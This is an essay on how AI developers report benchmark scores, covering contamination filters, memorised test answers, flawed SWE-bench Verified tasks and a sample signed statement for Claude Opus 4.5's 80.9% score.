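Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters for keeping test questions out of the training data. Anthropic deleted documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, had 20-token sequences that overlapped by more than 40% with a longer test, or contained a canary string. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand. They found little contamination for "many evaluations", but Anthropic names only Humanity's Last Exam.

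The filters missed some questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On one that asks for the sum of two numbers, Claude's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised. Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

Anthropic doesn't mention SWE-bench in its account of decontamination, and the filters look poorly suited to it. If a 10,000-token source file includes a 100-token fix for one of the tasks, only about 1% of the file matches the benchmark, so the overlap filter would probably keep it. Filtering by canary string wouldn't catch the file either, because ordinary project code doesn't contain one.

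The card also reports an adjusted score for the airline part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Claude scored 67.9% on the original questions and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. Anthropic later corrected the card, which had stated that Claude trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Claude had also trained on the public test questions, so Anthropic replaced a graph of public test scores with results on questions that Claude had not trained on.

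Anthropic did examine SWE-bench for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in April. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page in an online summary of the card, a Claude model compared each fix with the original one and rated from 0 to 1 how likely Mythos was to have memorised it. *Section 6*, from the same summary, reports that the gains held up wherever Anthropic set the cut-off. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't settle its doubts about contamination.

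Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has no general section on decontamination. Anthropic instead deals with problems one benchmark at a time:

| Benchmark | Problem | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt (physics) | 31 of 71 problems were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted | A score on a corrected version |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software) | On 34 of 200 tasks, the original program scored below 90% on its own tests | A score on the other 166 |
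| DeepSWE (programming) | Hidden tests rejected some valid programs | The original score, with a warning |
| ArXivMath (mathematics) | The problems date from June 2026, and so may some of the training data | The original score, with a warning that nobody had checked |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The model might find answers online | A score that counts answers from such sources as wrong |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken | The original score, without a warning |

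The missing warning for SWE-bench Pro matters because Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. Assuming Anthropic used the public tasks that OpenAI audited, at least 11 points of the score come from broken tasks, some of which have tests that are too easy to pass.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra, also from September. They told Fortune (2026) that the system card gives "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, not even the number of questions. OpenAI also revised some of Astra's scores around the launch, mostly in one direction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the version of the model, the software around it and the run. But a developer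 that repeats a test should publish the average or every run, because publishing only the best result raises the score by luck alone.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures are more useful. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have leaked into the training data. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the consultancy noze that cites OpenAI's announcement, the model scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder.

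Outsiders have published some of the most informative figures on Chinese open-weight models. Qin and colleagues, rather than the developer Baidu, measured how much of each test ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they call for decontamination reports and adjusted scores to become standard practice.

None of these developers names a person who is responsible for a benchmark score in the way an actuary is responsible for a valuation. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision about safety precautions, but it names nobody as responsible for the SWE-bench result.

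### A sample statement for the 80.9% score

**The statement below is an illustration. Anthropic did not write or approve it.** It uses information available on 23 February 2026, the day OpenAI published its audit and stopped reporting the benchmark. The last column marks what is missing from the public record.

| Entry | Illustrative wording | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | To compare Claude Opus 4.5 with other models at fixing bugs in popular Python projects. Not for predicting how often it will fix bugs in other software. | **Not public:** the use Anthropic had in mind. This wording is invented. |
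| Source | 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with tests by the projects' own programmers. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024. | None |
| Review done | Three engineers checked each task in 2024. At least six checked each of 138 tasks for the 2026 audit. | **Not public:** whether Anthropic checked any tasks |
| Known defects | About 82 tasks have seriously flawed tests or descriptions. The 2026 audit did not cover 362 others. | **Not public:** how Claude did on the 82 |
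| Contamination checks | Anthropic filtered its training data and searched them by hand. OpenAI later got Claude to quote part of an original fix. | **Not public:** whether Anthropic searched for SWE-bench, and how many tasks had leaked |
| Adjustment | None. The score is an average of five runs. Without the 82 flawed tasks, it would be between 77% and 97%. | **Not public:** the exact adjusted score |
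| Remaining uncertainty | The choice of tasks could move the score about 3.5 points either way. Flawed tests may have lowered it, and leaked fixes may have raised it. | **Not public:** the size of either bias |
| Reliance on others | The projects' programmers supplied the tests, and OpenAI selected the tasks. The signatory no longer accepts that all 500 are solvable. | **Not public:** which parts Anthropic takes responsibility for |
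| Signatory | Name, qualifications and date | **Not public:** all of it |

Only the source can be filled in completely. Anthropic could supply nearly everything else from its own records, but it would need OpenAI's list of flawed tasks to calculate the adjusted score.

The statement should also mention whether Claude used *extended thinking*, a mode in which it reasons for longer before answering. Anthropic reports a score of 80.9% without extended thinking and 80.6% with it. The difference is trivial, but most of the other results in the same table are with extended thinking.

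### Which entries would change a reader's decision

In the card, Anthropic compares Claude's score with 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The three-point gap amounts to 15 tasks. Claude could have gained all 15 on the 82 flawed tasks, for instance if it had memorized function names that the other model had not. A software company that had read the entry on defects would have good reason to ignore the gap when choosing between the two models. It could instead test both on some of its own old bugs.

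The entry on contamination matters most to a company with private code. Claude's training data may include the fixes for popular Python projects, but it can't include a fix that the company's programmers haven't written yet. If leaked fixes raised the score much, the company should expect a success rate lower than 80.9%, though nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much lower.

A safety team would use the score differently. Anthropic includes a set of hard SWE-bench Verified tasks in its tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set on such tests, below which it could easily rule out that ability. Anthropic still ruled it out, partly because none of 18 heavy users on its staff thought Claude could fully replace a junior researcher. For this purpose, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high,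 and bad tests that reject correct programs can make a model seem less capable than it is. The safety team should therefore assume that Claude could have solved the flawed tasks, while the company buying a coding assistant should not. The statement should begin with the intended use because it determines how to treat such flaws.

A named signatory would give the software company somebody to ask about the 82 tasks, though the name wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the score.

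Mythos Preview later scored 93.9% on the same benchmark, according to *Overview*, another page of the online summary. That is about 470 tasks, but only 418 remain without the 82 flawed ones, so Mythos must have passed at least 51 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them. Anthropic's comparison of fixes helps to show which, but not completely, because a model that has memorized the name of a required option can still write a program that looks nothing like the original fix. Readers of the 93.9% score would need the entries on defects and contamination even more than readers of the 80.9% score.

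### What developers could have known in August 2024

OpenAI could have found many of the defects before it released SWE-bench Verified. It had set up its review of 1,699 tasks to remove tests that rejected correct programs, so it knew the original SWE-bench contained such tests. The function name in the pylint task and the two extra bugs in the SymPy task were already in those projects' public records.

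A second team could have rechecked a random 100 of the 500 tasks. If 82 of the 500 were flawed and the team was as thorough as the 2026 team, it would probably have found between 10 and 23 flawed tasks. OpenAI could then have published an estimate of the errors that remained. The estimate would hardly have affected rankings at the time, since the top ten models spanned 19 points a month after the launch. But readers would have known that a perfect score might be impossible and that small gaps between models would eventually mean very little.

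The risk of contamination was also easy to foresee, because the tasks and fixes came from public projects. A statement in 2024 could have advised every developer to search its training data for the fixes before reporting a score.

But nobody could have carried out the 2026 audit in 2024, because it started from the tasks that o3 struggled with, and o3 did not exist yet. When models fail most tasks, their failures are little help in finding the faulty tasks. It was also impossible to know in 2024 which fixes Claude Opus 4.5 would memorise, since Anthropic trained it on web data collected up to May 2025.

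The best time for a fuller statement was November 2025, when Anthropic published the score. By then the benchmark had been public for over a year, and strong models were repeatedly failing some tasks. Anthropic had the training data and Claude's result on every task, so it could have searched that data for the original fixes and asked engineers to look at the tasks Claude always failed. Readers learned a lot about the benchmark from the February audit, but Anthropic could have discovered much of it three months earlier.

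### The same entries for a training set

Suppose a seller claims that an assistant built on Claude Fable 5.1 can answer medical questions in Swahili, and offers the model's training data as support. The intended use is clear, but almost every other entry in the statement would be empty. Anthropic lists the sources only as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it removes duplicates and uses classifiers, but gives no error rates and doesn't say how much of the text is in Swahili or concerns medicine. It warns that the quality of Claude's answers "varies by language", which is useful but too general for this claim. The seller can't describe any adjustments or estimate the remaining uncertainty, and relies on Anthropic for everything. A newer card wouldn't have helped, because *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026)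 found no meaningful change in the training summary for the November model. An honest signatory would decline to support the claim from the training data, and would have Swahili-speaking doctors test the assistant instead.

### How much work a statement would take

OpenAI's two reviews show roughly how much work this takes. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of 5,097 individual reviews. In 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828, and another team then verified the problems they found. OpenAI doesn't report how long a review took. At an hour each, the 2024 work would take one person about two and a half years, and the 2026 work about five months.

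Having six engineers check all 500 tasks would take 3,000 hours at the same rate. That is too much work to repeat for every score, but the tasks stay the same from one model to the next, so developers could share one audit. If they reported scores for 30 models, the audit would come to 100 hours of work per model.

The rest takes less work. Anthropic had already run the benchmark five times, so it had about 2,500 results and could have left out the flawed tasks in minutes. OpenAI's test for memorised fixes involved up to 15 turns with each of three models on each task, or as many as 22,500 turns, but AI models did nearly all of that work, and people only had to read the strongest examples. Searching the training data takes more work, although a developer can look for many benchmarks at once.

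Writing the statement might take a day or two once the results are ready. The Actuarial Standards Board lets actuaries report unresolved doubts, repairs and adjustments "in summary form", and the sample statement fits on about a page. A small developer that couldn't afford its own checks could cite OpenAI's audit and mark the other entries as unknown, which would take an afternoon.
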